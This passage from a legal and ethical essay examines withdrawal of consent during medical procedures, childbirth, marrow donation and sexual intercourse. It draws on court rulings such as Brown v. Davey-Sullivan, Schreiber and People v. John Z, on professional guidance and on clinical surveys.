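Levin's lawyers also argued that a patient should not have to prove that stopping was feasible. They said the danger of stopping is a defence, so a doctor who relies on it should have to prove it. The Supreme Court of Guam disagreed and quoted the Georgia judges' warning about harassment.

That warning does not seem to justify the rule. A patient who is only disappointed with the result of an operation cannot win, because she must first prove that she unmistakably told the doctor to stop. That requirement already excludes most of the claims the Georgia judges feared. The clinician also knows why she carried on and has the notes, while the patient may have been lying under a drape. It would be fairer to require the clinician to show that stopping was dangerous, at least when the patient has proved that she said stop.

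The practical burden on a patient depends on when she needs an expert witness, in these cases a clinician whom she usually has to pay to review the records and testify. She doesn't need one to prove that she withdrew consent, because anyone who was in the room can say what they heard and a jury can decide whether to believe them. Whether stopping was feasible is usually a medical question, but not always. The Kentucky judges thought that Coulter could easily prove it was feasible, since the staff had taken the cuff off during surgery without complications. The Massachusetts Appeals Court held that jurors need no expert to tell them whether an X-ray examination can stop. The technologists in that case had testified that they normally stop when a patient asks.

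Patients who say stop during childbirth have a much harder time in court. On 6 August 2026, the Mississippi Supreme Court dismissed a claim about an episiotomy, a cut that widens the vaginal opening during birth, in *Shani M. Brown v. Dr. Barbara Davey-Sullivan*. Brown's doctors had induced labour at 37 weeks because she had gestational diabetes and other complications. She had signed a form that authorised "vaginal delivery with possible laceration/episiotomy repairs". According to her sworn complaint, the labour moved so fast that the epidural did not relieve her pain properly. As the baby's head was emerging, the obstetrician said she was going to perform an episiotomy. Brown said "no" and "please don't cut me". The obstetrician cut her without explaining why, and Brown says she later needed reconstructive surgery.

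Brown represented herself in the early stages of the case and never produced an expert. The Mississippi Supreme Court agreed that she could prove without one that she had said "don't cut me". But it adopted the feasibility condition and held that she needed an expert to prove that the obstetrician could have complied without harming her or the baby. The only dissenting justice thought that Brown had appealed against the wrong order, and did not discuss the test.

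Two steps in the majority's reasoning are doubtful. The first is its reading of the form. Brown later argued that she had agreed only to the repair of an episiotomy, and the judges replied that nobody can consent to the repair without consenting to the cut. But the same phrase on the form covers repairs to a laceration (a tear), and it would be odd to read that as permission to tear her. A woman can sensibly agree to let the doctor close a wound if she ends up with one.

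The judges' view of which procedure was under way is also doubtful. They held that Brown had withdrawn her consent in the middle of a procedure, meaning the delivery. If the procedure was the episiotomy, she had refused it before it started, and the feasibility condition would not obviously apply. Mary Ziegler, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, made this criticism in Mississippi Today's *Mississippi Supreme Court raises bar for patients to sue*, and predicted that the distinction would confuse patients whose care involves several interventions. Nobody could have stopped the delivery, but the obstetrician had not begun to cut, so there was no unfinished incision to make safe.

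Ziegler also expects that only patients with money, or with injuries severe enough that a lawyer will pay the experts in advance, will now be able to bring such cases. The obstetrician's lawyer, Stephen Kruger, replied that the baby had been born healthy, and asked where everyone would be if the obstetrician had not made the cut and something had gone wrong. The question is fair, because she had seconds to decide, but a healthy birth after an episiotomy does not show that the episiotomy was necessary.

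Law firms have started to advise hospitals on how to respond. Hamilton (2026), in *Mississippi Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Claims Arising from Withdrawn Medical Consent*, tells them to focus on exactly when the patient objected, her condition, how far the procedure had progressed and what would have happened if it had been stopped. These are the right facts to examine because the consequences of stopping can change within minutes, but usually only the clinician is able to record them.

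### What to tell the patient before going on

Janice Schreiber's obstetrician, Dr Figge, continued with an attempted vaginal birth after she withdrew her consent. She had given birth twice by caesarean section when she became pregnant again in 1987. Figge recommended trying a vaginal birth this time, and she agreed, believing that she could change her mind during labour. Figge believed that her choice was final unless her symptoms called for a caesarean.

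At eight in the morning, four hours after she arrived at the hospital in labour, she told Figge that she wanted a caesarean after all. He urged her to continue, and half an hour later broke the sac of fluid around the baby to speed up labour. She then developed severe abdominal pain, unlike her contractions, and had her husband ask a nurse to repeat her request to Figge. She asked again at one o'clock. He answered curtly that if every woman who wanted a caesarean got one, all deliveries would be caesareans. She was too intimidated to ask again, and he took her silence for agreement. At 3.40 the baby's heart rate fell. Figge performed an emergency caesarean soon after four, but the womb had ruptured and deprived the baby of oxygen. Kimberly Schreiber was born unable to speak or to move below the neck. Both sides accepted that she would have been healthy if Figge had delivered her before 3.29.

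In *Schreiber v. Physicians Insurance Co. of Wisconsin* (1999), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that Janice Schreiber had withdrawn her consent to a vaginal birth, though she had never said "the magic words, 'I revoke'". She had asked her doctor for a caesarean three times in person and once through the nurse, and the judges wondered what more she could have done to convince him. They rejected the trial judge's view that the time for such decisions passes when a procedure begins. They said that most procedures do reach a point of no return, but at different times, and that a patient can still change her mind as long as she has other medically viable options, as Schreiber did all day with a caesarean.

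The judges said her withdrawal created "a blank slate". Figge had to go through the options and their risks with her again and let her choose, even if none of the medical risks had changed. The trial judge had required a new discussion only after a substantial medical change, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that withdrawing consent is a substantial legal change, which also requires one. To decide whether Figge's failure to hold that discussion had caused the injury, the judges asked what Janice herself would have chosen, not what a reasonable patient would have.

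Unlike Mims and Brown, Schreiber did not claim battery. She relied on Wisconsin's informed-consent law, which requires doctors to tell patients about viable alternatives. Because labour would continue regardless, her objection to a vaginal birth was in effect a request for a caesarean. Myse, dissenting at an earlier stage of *Schreiber* (1998), argued that no court can make a doctor give treatment that he considers inadvisable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court addressed this objection by narrowing its decision. It said that patients have no right to demand whatever treatment they like, and that doctors need not perform procedures that they consider medically unviable, lack the skill for or object to morally. Figge had none of these reasons, and he testified that he would have performed the caesarean if she had persisted.

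In the Canadian case of *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), the doctors stopped when the patient asked. Giovanna Ciarlariello had developed a violent headache in December 1980, and doctors examined the arteries of her brain by angiogram. During a second angiogram she began to hyperventilate and asked them to stop. Bélanger-Hardy (1993), in *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination*, recounts that she panicked, recovered and then told them to go on. The angiogram left her quadriplegic.

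According to Bélanger-Hardy, the lower courts gave great weight to the doctors' medical judgement, while the Supreme Court of Canada gave priority to the patient's right to decide. The doctors won in all three courts. The Supreme Court also considered *Nightingale v. Kaplovitch*, a 1989 Ontario trial decision. It held that a patient who has stopped a procedure can consent to resuming it, and that her new consent must be informed. The doctors must tell her about any material change in the risks, and any change in circumstances that could alter how she weighs the benefits and drawbacks of continuing. They must also be able to prove that she understood. Proving this could have been a serious problem because Ciarlariello spoke mainly Italian, but the judges were satisfied that her consent was valid.

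In Canada the doctor only has to tell the patient what has changed, while in Wisconsin the doctor must start the discussion again. The Canadian rule seems better suited to an angiogram, because a long conversation would leave the patient lying there longer with a tube in her artery. The Wisconsin rule suits a labour that still has hours to go. It also guards against what happened to Schreiber, whose doctor responded to each request by urging her to carry on.

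Both rules deal mainly with information, but a well-informed patient can still give in to pressure. Bélanger-Hardy discusses pressure from the patient's condition, the hospital surroundings and the patient's relationship with the staff. All of these are strong when she is lying on the table and the people she has just told to stop are asking whether they may continue. If she says yes a minute after panicking, the doctors ought to make sure she knows she can still say no.

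### Does the clinician get a veto?

*Shine v. Vega*, a 1999 Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, concerned an emergency doctor who forced a breathing tube into Catherine Shine during a severe asthma attack, despite her repeated and vigorous objections. The Massachusetts Appeals Court cites the case as authority that clinicians must respect a capable patient's refusal, even in an emergency and even if the treatment could save her life. But if a patient agrees to a procedure and withdraws consent after it has started, the appeals court lets her sue for battery only if stopping was feasible.

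The objection to the feasibility condition is that it lets the clinician overrule a competent adult. Under the Georgia wording, the clinician may continue if stopping would be "detrimental to the patient's health". Stopping almost any useful treatment meets this description, because the patient loses whatever good it would have done her, so she could stop only a treatment that was doing her no good. The condition also makes no allowance for a patient who understands the danger and wants to stop anyway, even though she could have accepted the same danger an hour earlier by refusing to start.

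Defenders of the condition can reply that it concerns harm from leaving the procedure unfinished, not from the illness, and that a surgeon who abandons an operation may be liable if the patient dies. Judges have attached no such condition to sexual consent, presumably because stopping sex creates no such danger. The surgeon's judgment also isn't final, because a court can later hear other doctors on whether the danger was real. Some versions of the condition are narrower than Georgia's. In Canada, the clinician may continue only if stopping would "seriously endanger" the patient, and the official commentary on a European treaty on medicine takes a similar position on operations.

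This reply works if the condition allows the doctor only to bring the operation to a safe stop, not to finish it merely because the patient would be healthier for it. Judges have not always distinguished the two. In Brown's case, the Mississippi Supreme Court sometimes said she had to prove that the obstetrician could safely have stopped, and sometimes that the episiotomy was "not medically necessary". The second requirement is much harder on patients. Catherine Shine was entitled to refuse a breathing tube even though it may well have been medically necessary.

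The obstetrician has a stronger argument based on the risk to the baby. The Mississippi judges pointed out that the obstetrician had two patients, and Brown could not accept a risk to the baby as freely as she could accept a risk to herself. But the argument depends on how much danger the baby was in and how much the cut would have reduced it. No court heard evidence on either point, because the case ended before trial. By Brown's account, the obstetrician did not mention any danger to the baby before cutting. If there was any, saying so might have persuaded Brown to agree, and would have taken about as long as announcing the episiotomy.

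## Medical guidance, surveys and case reports

An obstetrician has seconds to decide whether to stop when a patient withdraws consent, though a court may later take years to decide whether the obstetrician should have stopped. The bodies that write guidance for clinicians agree that a patient may withdraw consent at any time, but disagree about how much danger entitles the clinician to carry on.

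Article 5 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, opened for signature at Oviedo in 1997, requires a patient's free and informed consent to treatment and allows her to withdraw it at any time. The article contains no exception for an operation that has already started, but the Council's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) provides one. According to the report, professional standards may oblige the doctor to continue despite a withdrawal "so as to avoid seriously endangering the health of the patient".

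This commentary isn't an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and its reasoning is a little awkward. It bases the exception on Article 4, which requires treatment to meet professional standards that professional bodies often write themselves. A limit on patients' power over doctors should probably not depend on what doctors agree among themselves. The emergency rule in Article 8, perhaps a more natural basis, covers only emergencies that prevent the doctor from obtaining consent, and a doctor can still ask a patient who has just said stop.

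Ontario's Health Care Consent Act (1996) also lets a capable patient withdraw consent at any time, and lets a substitute decision-maker do so for an incapable patient. The Act presumes that patients are capable. Its section on withdrawal has no exception for a procedure under way, so an Ontario surgeon who has to close an artery against the patient's wishes would presumably rely on the exception the Supreme Court of Canada recognised in Ciarlariello's case.

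The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, advises them in *Decision making and consent* (2020) to let patients know they can change their mind at any time. A patient who doesn't know this may never try to stop treatment.

### Four steps

The British and European guidance, taken together, gives clinicians a short sequence to follow when a patient objects.

1. Pause. The Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* tells practitioners to stop the procedure if at all possible. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), in *Informed consent for endoscopic procedures*, adds that anyone on the team should feel able to suggest a pause.
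2. Find out what the objection is. The patient may want more pain relief, a rest or an end to the procedure. The clinician also checks whether she understands where she is and what she is asking for.
3. Explain what will happen if the procedure ends here. Medical Protection advises doctors to tell patients that stopping will not compromise their care.
4. Stop, or go on only as far as a safe stopping point, if the patient still objects.

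According to the Council of Europe, doctors should respect a withdrawal of consent once the patient knows the consequences. A doctor who took that literally might keep operating while he explained them. If he pauses first, the patient can listen without enduring what she objects to.

The explanation should also address what the patient cares about. The British Society of Gastroenterology's *BSG Guideline for obtaining valid consent for gastrointestinal endoscopy procedures* (2023) emphasises understanding patients' values. One patient might accept ten more minutes of pain to avoid emptying her bowels again for a second appointment, while another might much rather come back.

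The texts set different thresholds for continuing. The Department of Health mentions a genuine risk to the patient's life, the Council of Europe a serious danger to her health, and ESGE immediate harm. Suppose a doctor has found a polyp in the bowel but has not begun to remove it when the patient says stop. Leaving it there means a second procedure and perhaps some worry, but that doesn't justify continuing under any of these standards. If the doctor has already cut into the polyp and it is bleeding, all three might allow him to control the bleeding, though the Department of Health's standard would do so only if her life is at risk.

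ESGE accepts that a team dealing with such bleeding may need to restrain the patient and reassess her sedation, and it suggests discussing the decision with the rest of the team. More sedation may be the safest way to keep her still, but it prevents her from saying anything else. If there is time for even one sentence, the doctor should tell her about the bleeding before sedating her further, because she may then agree to treatment.

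All of this is expert opinion. ESGE called its document a position statement because there was little good evidence, and it included only statements that everyone in its working group agreed on. When ESGE surveyed its member societies in 2022, 56 per cent of countries had no local guidance on consent to endoscopy.

### What doctors and patients say they would do

The best-known survey on this question is *Issues of consent in colonoscopy* (1999). Ward, Shah and colleagues wanted to know what a doctor should do if a patient withdraws consent partway through a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They posted questionnaires to 100 members of the British Society of Gastroenterology and wrote to 100 patients who had had the procedure under intravenous sedation.

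Of the 59 eligible consultants who replied, only one would stop the examination after a single request, 51 would stop if the patient asked repeatedly, and seven would complete it. One of those seven nevertheless believed that a sedated patient can make a rational decision. Of the 51 patients who returned a usable questionnaire, 25 thought the doctor should stop immediately and 26 thought the doctor should continue.

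The consultants' answers are ambiguous, though they look bad beside today's guidance. A doctor who waits for a second request may have paused after the first to ask what was wrong, which is consistent with the four steps, or may have kept pushing the camera in, which is not.

The patients' answers give some support to doctors who carry on, because many patients apparently want them to. With only 51 replies, the true share who would want an immediate stop could easily be anywhere between about 35 and 63 per cent, even if the respondents were typical. But the doctor does not need to know the share, because he can ask each patient beforehand. If he has forgotten to ask, he should stop at the first request. Stopping to check delays a patient who wanted him to continue by a minute, while carrying on puts a patient who meant what she said through several more minutes of an examination she had refused.

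Surveys of this kind cannot show what doctors actually do. Respondents imagine a clear request, but in a real procedure the patient may say "stop" between groans, while the doctor is running late. Doctors may also describe themselves as more responsive than they are, although this is presumably less true of the consultants who admitted that they would ignore a first request.

To find out what happens when patients object during a procedure, researchers would have to record procedures, count the objections, and note how long staff took to respond and what they did. ESGE wants doctors to note the circumstances of each withdrawal in the endoscopy report. Those notes would be useful, but they would leave out withdrawals that the doctor mistook for cries of pain.

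Some patients also want to stop but never say so. In *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy*, women described agreeing to the procedure without an anaesthetic because it seemed to be the only quick way to get a diagnosis, and some had reason to suspect cancer. One had heard it would be like a smear test, and fainted afterwards. If a woman thinks stopping means waiting months to learn whether she has cancer, she has a strong reason to endure the pain. An audit that counted only requests to stop would miss her. Telling her that stopping won't affect her care is not enough unless the clinic can offer her another appointment soon, with better pain relief.

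### Sedation

Clinicians often cannot tell whether a sedated patient has the capacity to withdraw consent. The Department of Health accepts that if the patient lacks capacity, continuing may sometimes be justified in her best interests. ESGE tells doctors to stop if they cannot reach a clear conclusion about capacity, unless stopping would cause immediate harm. If the objection is about pain or discomfort, Medical Protection advises doctors to comply even if the patient lacks capacity.

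ESGE's rule seems right for an ordinary examination. A doctor who stops unnecessarily makes the patient come back another day, but one who continues wrongly overrides someone who was able to refuse. The rule would have made little difference to Mrs Connolly, the English angiogram patient, because her doctors had found an emergency.

The doctor's justification for resuming is less clear. The Department of Health forbids staff to give patients routine pre-operative medication before asking for their consent, presumably because the drugs may affect the answer. So if a sedated patient says stop, receives a painkiller and then says "all right, carry on", her agreement is no more reliable than that of any other sedated patient. The best explanation is that the doctor still relies on the consent she gave before the sedative. Her objection suspended that consent until he found out what she meant,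 and she turned out to want pain relief. If she had clearly refused the rest of the examination, her consent would have ended, and he might have to wait until the sedative wore off before asking for it again.

Sedation can also make patients forget that they objected. *Assessing the Stability and Safety of Procedure during Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection*, a randomised trial of sedation methods for removing growths from the gut lining, lists amnesia among the goals of sedation for endoscopy. Doctors and patients in the trial differed over which method was more satisfactory. One explanation in the paper is that patients who had seemed comfortable could remember the procedure and disliked it for that reason.

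A patient's later satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that she didn't object. A patient who begged the doctor to stop but has forgotten doing so may give him a good score. She will not complain or sue, so he may conclude that he was right to persist. Some of the colonoscopy patients who told Ward and colleagues that doctors should continue may have forgotten the worst of their examination. A patient who forgets pain has reason to mind it less afterwards, but her forgetting doesn't give the doctor permission retrospectively.

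This problem is harder when the patient who objects has dementia. In 2016 a Dutch doctor put a sedative in the coffee of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had earlier requested euthanasia in writing. When she tried to get up during the procedure, her family held her while the doctor finished. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such a written request when dementia has left the patient unable to express her will. The courts did not treat her resistance as a withdrawal of consent, though on Sun's view of the body it should have ended any permission the doctor had.

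### Awake brain surgery

Surgeons sometimes keep a patient awake while they remove a tumour near brain areas needed for speech. The surgeon applies a weak electric current to one spot at a time while the patient names pictures. If she can't find a word, the surgeon leaves that spot alone.

This procedure depends on the patient's cooperation in a way that a colonoscopy does not. If she refuses to name any more pictures, the mapping ends, whatever the surgeon thinks. But the surgeon cannot leave her skull open, so part of the operation has to continue.

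Patients sometimes become unable to take part in an awake craniotomy. In *Failed awake craniotomy* (2013), Nossek and colleagues reviewed 424 of these operations and counted 27 failures. In 18 of them the team could not communicate adequately with the patient, and the other nine failed because of seizures. A patient may stop communicating because she is drowsy, confused or unwilling, so these figures don't show how many wanted the operation to end.

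A patient may say "I can't do this any more" once the mapping has begun. The team can pause, treat her pain and let her rest. If she still wants to stop, the surgeon could wind up by putting her to sleep and closing the skull, or he could put her to sleep and go on removing the tumour without her help. He may think she would want the second, since she came to have the tumour out, but it is a different operation with a different risk to her speech. She might reasonably prefer to keep the tumour for now and discuss it when she is no longer frightened.

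He should therefore ask her about this before the day of the operation. If she has said she would like him to continue under a general anaesthetic, he can do so unless she says something different during the operation. If nobody has asked her and she is too distressed to answer, he should do only what is needed to close safely, unless leaving the tumour half removed would endanger her.

### Labour and caesarean birth

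A woman in labour can refuse an intervention but can't stop the labour, so staff may feel that she has to accept some intervention. But the Department of Health says that a capable woman's refusal of treatment stands at any stage of pregnancy, even if it may lead to the death of the fetus. Its exception for procedures under way also mentions only the patient's own life. The Mississippi judges in Brown's case gave much more weight to the obstetrician having two patients.

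Practice does not always match this principle. *Shroud waving self-determination*, a study of obstetric violence in the Netherlands, reports that staff overrule 12 per cent of refusals of a caesarean during labour. Most women who have a caesarean don't refuse it, so this is not the share of caesareans that are forced. The figure also concerns women who refused before the operation began, so it cannot show what happens to women who object during it.

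One mother in the study shouted "NO!", got off the bed and tried to reach the door. Staff pushed her back and performed an emergency caesarean because they believed, from the electronic monitoring, that the baby was in danger. She had felt the baby kick and believed that nothing was wrong. The baby was healthy, and she expected the doctors to call the operation a success. Her account cannot establish whether the baby had been in danger. But nobody could have mistaken her objection for a cry of pain, and no operation had begun that would have been dangerous to abandon, so any justification had to come entirely from the danger to the baby.

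Pain is probably the most common reason for a woman to object during a caesarean. Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Inadequate neuraxial anaesthesia in patients undergoing elective caesarean section*, combined 54 randomised trials covering 3,497 patients who had planned caesareans under a spinal or epidural anaesthetic. About 15 per cent needed extra pain relief or anaesthesia. The trials didn't count how many asked the surgeon to stop. A woman may also need extra drugs without objecting, or object and receive none.

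A woman who says "stop, I can feel it" while her womb is open usually wants the pain to stop and the baby to be born. The surgeon can often pause while the anaesthetist gives her more pain relief or offers a general anaesthetic. If the baby needs to come out immediately, the surgeon may have to continue while the anaesthetist does this. Even then, the team should tell her that they have heard her and treat her words as a request they can meet, not just a complaint.

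### Agreeing on a signal

Dental patients cannot easily speak with a drill in their mouth, so many dentists ask them to raise a hand if they want a break. This largely solves the problem that defeated Mims in Georgia. If dentist and patient have agreed that a raised hand means stop, the dentist does not need to decide whether a moan withdraws consent, and the patient can complain without ending the treatment.

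Some evidence suggests that signals make treatment less stressful. In *Effect of Perceived Control on Stress Reduction in Pedodontic Patients* (1973), Norman Corah gave some children a device for signalling to the dentist. Those children reacted less strongly to the most stressful parts of the treatment, as measured by changes in their skin's electrical conductivity. The result is about how children feel when they have some control, and it doesn't show how quickly dentists stop when a patient signals.

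A stop signal is only useful if the dentist obeys it the first time. A patient who raises her hand and hears "nearly done" learns that the signal does nothing, and she may then grab the dentist's arm, which is much more dangerous. If the dentist has already drilled away part of a tooth, the patient will probably need a temporary filling before she leaves, but he can still stop at once, take the drill out and talk to her first.

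The same method could work for colonoscopy. Before giving the sedative, the doctor could agree with the patient that he will stop immediately if she raises her hand, and offer more pain relief if she only says it hurts. Patients who want him to persist could say so then. However, staff may start to ignore every other kind of objection. A patient who shouts "stop" but forgets to raise her hand has still asked the doctor to stop, and a heavily sedated patient may be unable to raise her hand.

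### The marrow donor who changes her mind

If a marrow donor stops partway through, the harm falls on the recipient. About a week before the transplant, the recipient begins chemotherapy, sometimes with radiation, to prepare for the donor's cells. The strongest form of this treatment destroys the recipient's own marrow. Meanwhile, the donor either prepares for an operation to take marrow from the pelvis or has several days of injections that move blood-forming cells into the bloodstream, where a machine can collect them.

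If the donor withdraws before the recipient's treatment starts, the hospital can look for someone else. The recipient loses time, which may be serious, but is otherwise no worse off. If the donor withdraws after the treatment has destroyed the recipient's marrow, the recipient can no longer make her own blood cells and will probably die unless the hospital quickly finds another source. Stopping is still easy for the donor, who can go home at any time before the collection begins.

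The American registry NMDP tells potential donors that joining creates no legal obligation, and that a late decision not to donate can be life-threatening for the recipient. Donors need to know both. But someone who first learns on the morning of the collection that a stranger could die without her donation is under enormous pressure to go ahead. The registry should therefore make sure that she is certain just before the recipient's treatment starts, because she can't refuse after that without endangering the recipient.

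In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), Robert McFall asked an American court to order his cousin, David Shimp, to donate bone marrow. McFall had aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the marrow stops making enough blood cells. Shimp had taken a first test, which suggested he was a match, and then refused to go any further. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not compel him to donate, because doing so would "defeat the sanctity of the individual". McFall died about two weeks later.

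Shimp had agreed only to a test, and disease had damaged McFall's marrow. The moral case against a donor who withdraws late is much stronger than the case against Shimp, because doctors have already destroyed the recipient's marrow in reliance on her offer. The case is similarly stronger in the version of Thomson's violinist example where a second volunteer has gone home.

That probably does not change whether a court should force her. The judge in *McFall v. Shimp* objected to what the state would have to do to an unwilling person's body, and that would be the same in both cases. Somebody would have to hold her down or anaesthetise her against her will and put needles into her pelvis. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow a county court's decision, but its reasoning applies here. Making her pay compensation would not involve touching her, though the threat of it could discourage people from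 joining a registry.

She still owes the recipient something. She should tell the registry immediately, because every hour of notice helps the hospital find a half-matched relative or stored umbilical cord blood. If she is frightened of the operation, she should at least consider whether a machine could collect the cells from her blood instead.

Hospitals can also prevent the problem by collecting and freezing the donor's cells before starting the recipient's treatment. NMDP required this in 2020, when the pandemic made it likely that donors would fall ill or couriers would be unable to travel. A donor could then withdraw while the recipient still had her own marrow. But freezing kills some of the cells, and if the recipient becomes too ill for a transplant, the donor has gone through the collection for nothing. Hospitals that prefer fresh cells for these reasons accept a small risk that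 the donor will withdraw when it is too late to replace her.

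## Court rulings and statutes on sexual consent withdrawn during the act

When a woman agrees to sex, then says stop after it has begun and is forced to continue, courts have generally treated this as a wrong of some kind, but some have doubted that it is rape. The doubt comes from the traditional definition of rape as penetration without consent. If the woman consented when penetration happened, a defence lawyer can argue that withdrawing her consent later does not make it rape.

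On the *complete-at-start view*, this argument succeeds because the forbidden act happens in an instant, so a man who then forces the woman to continue is guilty at most of a lesser offence, such as assault. On the *continuing-act view*, the law treats intercourse as lasting from start to end, and she must consent throughout.

### The complete-at-start view

In *State v. Way* (1979), jurors asked a North Carolina trial judge whether a person can withdraw consent. The judge told them that she can, and that continuing by force or threats is then rape. The North Carolina Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong, because a man whose partner consented to the penetration is not guilty of rape. The court gave no other analysis and cited no authority, which is why the Court of Appeals of Maryland found the decision unpersuasive in *State v. Baby* (2008).

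The California Court of Appeal's *In re John Z* (2001) summarises *People v. Vela* (1985) as holding that a man who continued intercourse against a woman's will did not commit forcible rape if she had consented to the initial penetration. He could still be guilty of assault and battery. The California judges in *Vela* reasoned that the essence of rape is the outrage a woman feels at being violated, and that she could hardly feel as much outrage if she had agreed to the intercourse at first.

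This reasoning depends on a guess about how women feel. A woman might instead be more distressed when the person who ignores her is someone she trusted a few minutes earlier. Even if the guess were right on average, courts in other rape cases do not measure the victim's outrage before deciding whether a crime took place.

In *Maouloud Baby v. State of Maryland*, the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland, then the state's intermediate appeal court, defended at greater length the view that the act is legally complete at penetration, so withdrawing consent afterwards does not make it rape. The judges admitted that most authority was against them, but they believed Maryland had inherited an old English rule that treated rape as an injury to a father's or husband's interest in a woman's chastity. Under that rule, penetration did the damage and whatever followed mattered less. The judges thought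 they had to apply the rule until the state's highest court or its legislature changed it.

The Court of Appeals of Maryland, then the state's highest court, rejected this history. Henry de Bracton, writing in the thirteenth century, already described punishments for raping any woman, including a prostitute. In 1631 an English court convicted Lord Audley of rape for helping another man to force himself on Audley's wife. That verdict would make no sense if the law had treated the husband as the victim. Maryland adopted English common law in 1639, when the property theory was long out of date.

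The intermediate court had also relied on *Battle v. State* (1980), in which Maryland's highest court remarked that "ordinarily" there is no rape if a woman withdraws consent after penetration. The highest court now treated that remark as dictum, a comment that did not affect the outcome and so does not bind later courts. The issue in *Battle* had been whether a woman can withdraw consent before penetration.

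### The continuing-act view

The best-known ruling on the other side is the Privy Council's *R v Kaitamaki* (1984). The Privy Council, in London, was then New Zealand's final court of appeal. A jury had convicted Kaitamaki of breaking into a woman's flat and raping her twice. He said that on the second occasion he at first believed she was consenting, then realised she was not, and carried on.

Under New Zealand's Crimes Act, intercourse was "complete" upon penetration, which seemed to help the defendant. The Privy Council held that "complete" meant intercourse had begun, not that it had ended. Intercourse continues until the man withdraws, so a man who learns partway through that the woman does not consent commits rape if he does not stop.

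On Kaitamaki's own account, he realized during the act that the woman was not consenting, so the case was not strictly about withdrawing consent. But the reasoning applies equally if the woman changes her mind, because either way the man knows he is continuing without her consent.

It also fits the purpose of the rule about penetration, which makes rape easier to prove by requiring prosecutors to show only slight contact. That makes the rule an odd basis for a defence to rape. The Court of Appeals of Maryland quotes a Kansas decision that penetration "merely establishes a minimum amount of contact necessary to prove the offense".

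In *State v. Siering* (1994), Connecticut judges pointed out a worse consequence of the view that intercourse is legally complete at penetration. Under that view, a woman who withdrew consent during intercourse would be a victim of rape only if she broke free for a moment and the man then penetrated her again. A man strong enough to keep her from moving could not be prosecuted for rape. This objection is probably decisive, because using more force should not protect an attacker from a rape charge.

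The continuing-act view predates these cases. In 1874 the Vermont Supreme Court approved a jury instruction that a man commits rape if he forcibly continues after he knows that the woman has withdrawn her consent. Maine's highest court reached the same conclusion in *State v. Robinson* (1985), calling it common sense. But the Maine judges added a condition that later American courts have repeated: after the woman revokes her consent, intercourse becomes rape only if she then submits solely because of force or the threat of it.

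English lawyers had another reason to want a clear rule, because a man who does not withdraw might say that he has merely failed to act, and criminal law only occasionally punishes failures to act. *Sexual offences* (Withey, 2021), a set of teaching slides, presents section 79(2) of England's Sexual Offences Act 2003 as the answer, because it makes penetration a continuing act. English judges had already dealt with a similar problem in *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). Fagan drove onto a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move the car. The judges held that he was committing an assault for as long as he deliberately left the wheel there.

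### The case of John Z.

California's appeal courts disagreed after *People v. Roundtree* (2000) rejected *Vela*, so whether a man was guilty of rape could depend on which precedent the trial judge chose. The California Supreme Court settled the question in *People v. John Z* (2003).

In March 2000 a 17-year-old girl, whom the judges called Laura, went to a gathering at the home of John Z., who was also young enough to be tried in juvenile court. They had never met. She later testified that intercourse began in a dark bedroom without either of them speaking. After some minutes she told him that if he really cared about her he wouldn't be doing this, and that he should respect that she didn't want to. He answered that he did care about her.

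Laura then said she should be going and needed to go home. John replied, "Just give me a minute." Several minutes later she repeated that she needed to get home, and he asked for more time. More urgently, and close to tears, she said, "No. I have to go home." According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), she said he continued for about a minute and a half after that. The juvenile court judge believed Laura, rejected John's evidence completely and found that he had committed rape.

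John's lawyers argued that he had not committed rape, because Laura had consented at the start. The state supreme court assumed for the sake of argument that she had, but still upheld the finding. It held that withdrawing consent cancels any earlier consent, and that a man who forcibly persists after a woman withdraws hers commits rape. The majority rejected Vela's argument from outrage because California's rape statute did not make the crime depend on how outraged the victim was. They also thought that no reasonable person in John's position could have mistaken what Laura meant.

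In *People v. John Z*, Justice Brown agreed that a woman may stop intercourse at any time and that forcing her to continue is rape, but she dissented because she doubted that Laura had clearly told John to stop or that he had forced her to continue. Brown thought Laura's words could have been "requests for reassurance or demands for speed". Laura had agreed in court that she never told John "no" during the act. When the prosecutor asked why she had said she had to go, she answered that otherwise her mother might suspect something.

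Brown is right that "I need to go home" is ambiguous if someone says it once. But Laura's reason for wanting to leave doesn't matter. A woman who wants to stop because she is late has withdrawn her consent just as fully as one who wants to stop because she is frightened. Laura had also told John earlier that she didn't want to do this, and he answered only the part of her sentence about whether he cared. If he was unsure what the rest meant, he could have asked her, as a doctor can ask a patient who groans. Asking would have been even easier for him than for the doctor, who may have to interrupt delicate work.

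Brown's objection about force is harder to answer. California's statute required force, violence, duress, menace or fear of immediate injury. By Laura's account, John had held her by the waist with one hand, not hard enough to leave a bruise, though she also said that she could not get free. He did not threaten her. Brown asked whether persistence is force, and cited a California case suggesting that force must be substantially greater than the act itself involves. Counting persistence as force would make the force requirement redundant once a woman has withdrawn her consent, but not counting it would let a man ignore a plain "stop" and escape conviction for rape if he used no other force and made no threats.

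The second result seems much worse, but it is better for legislators to prevent it by removing the requirement of force than for judges to broaden the meaning of "force". In England and Wales, a prosecutor must prove that the woman did not consent and that the man did not reasonably believe she did, but need not prove force.

Brown also thought that the majority had neglected John's state of mind. In California, a defendant could argue that he honestly and reasonably believed the other person consented, and a reasonable doubt on this point required an acquittal. She worried that the juvenile court's finding could lengthen John's sentence if he committed a serious crime as an adult, and she asked whether someone who persists after consent is withdrawn deserves the same penalty as other rapists. The majority's principle does not settle that question, since a judge could regard the offence as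 rape and still pass a shorter sentence.

In *Withdrawing Consent During Intercourse*, a legal commentary published nine days after the decision, Sherry Colb (2003) thought the basic ruling should not be controversial. She expected the difficulties to come from ambiguous words and from partners who stop soon but not immediately.

### How quickly must a person stop?

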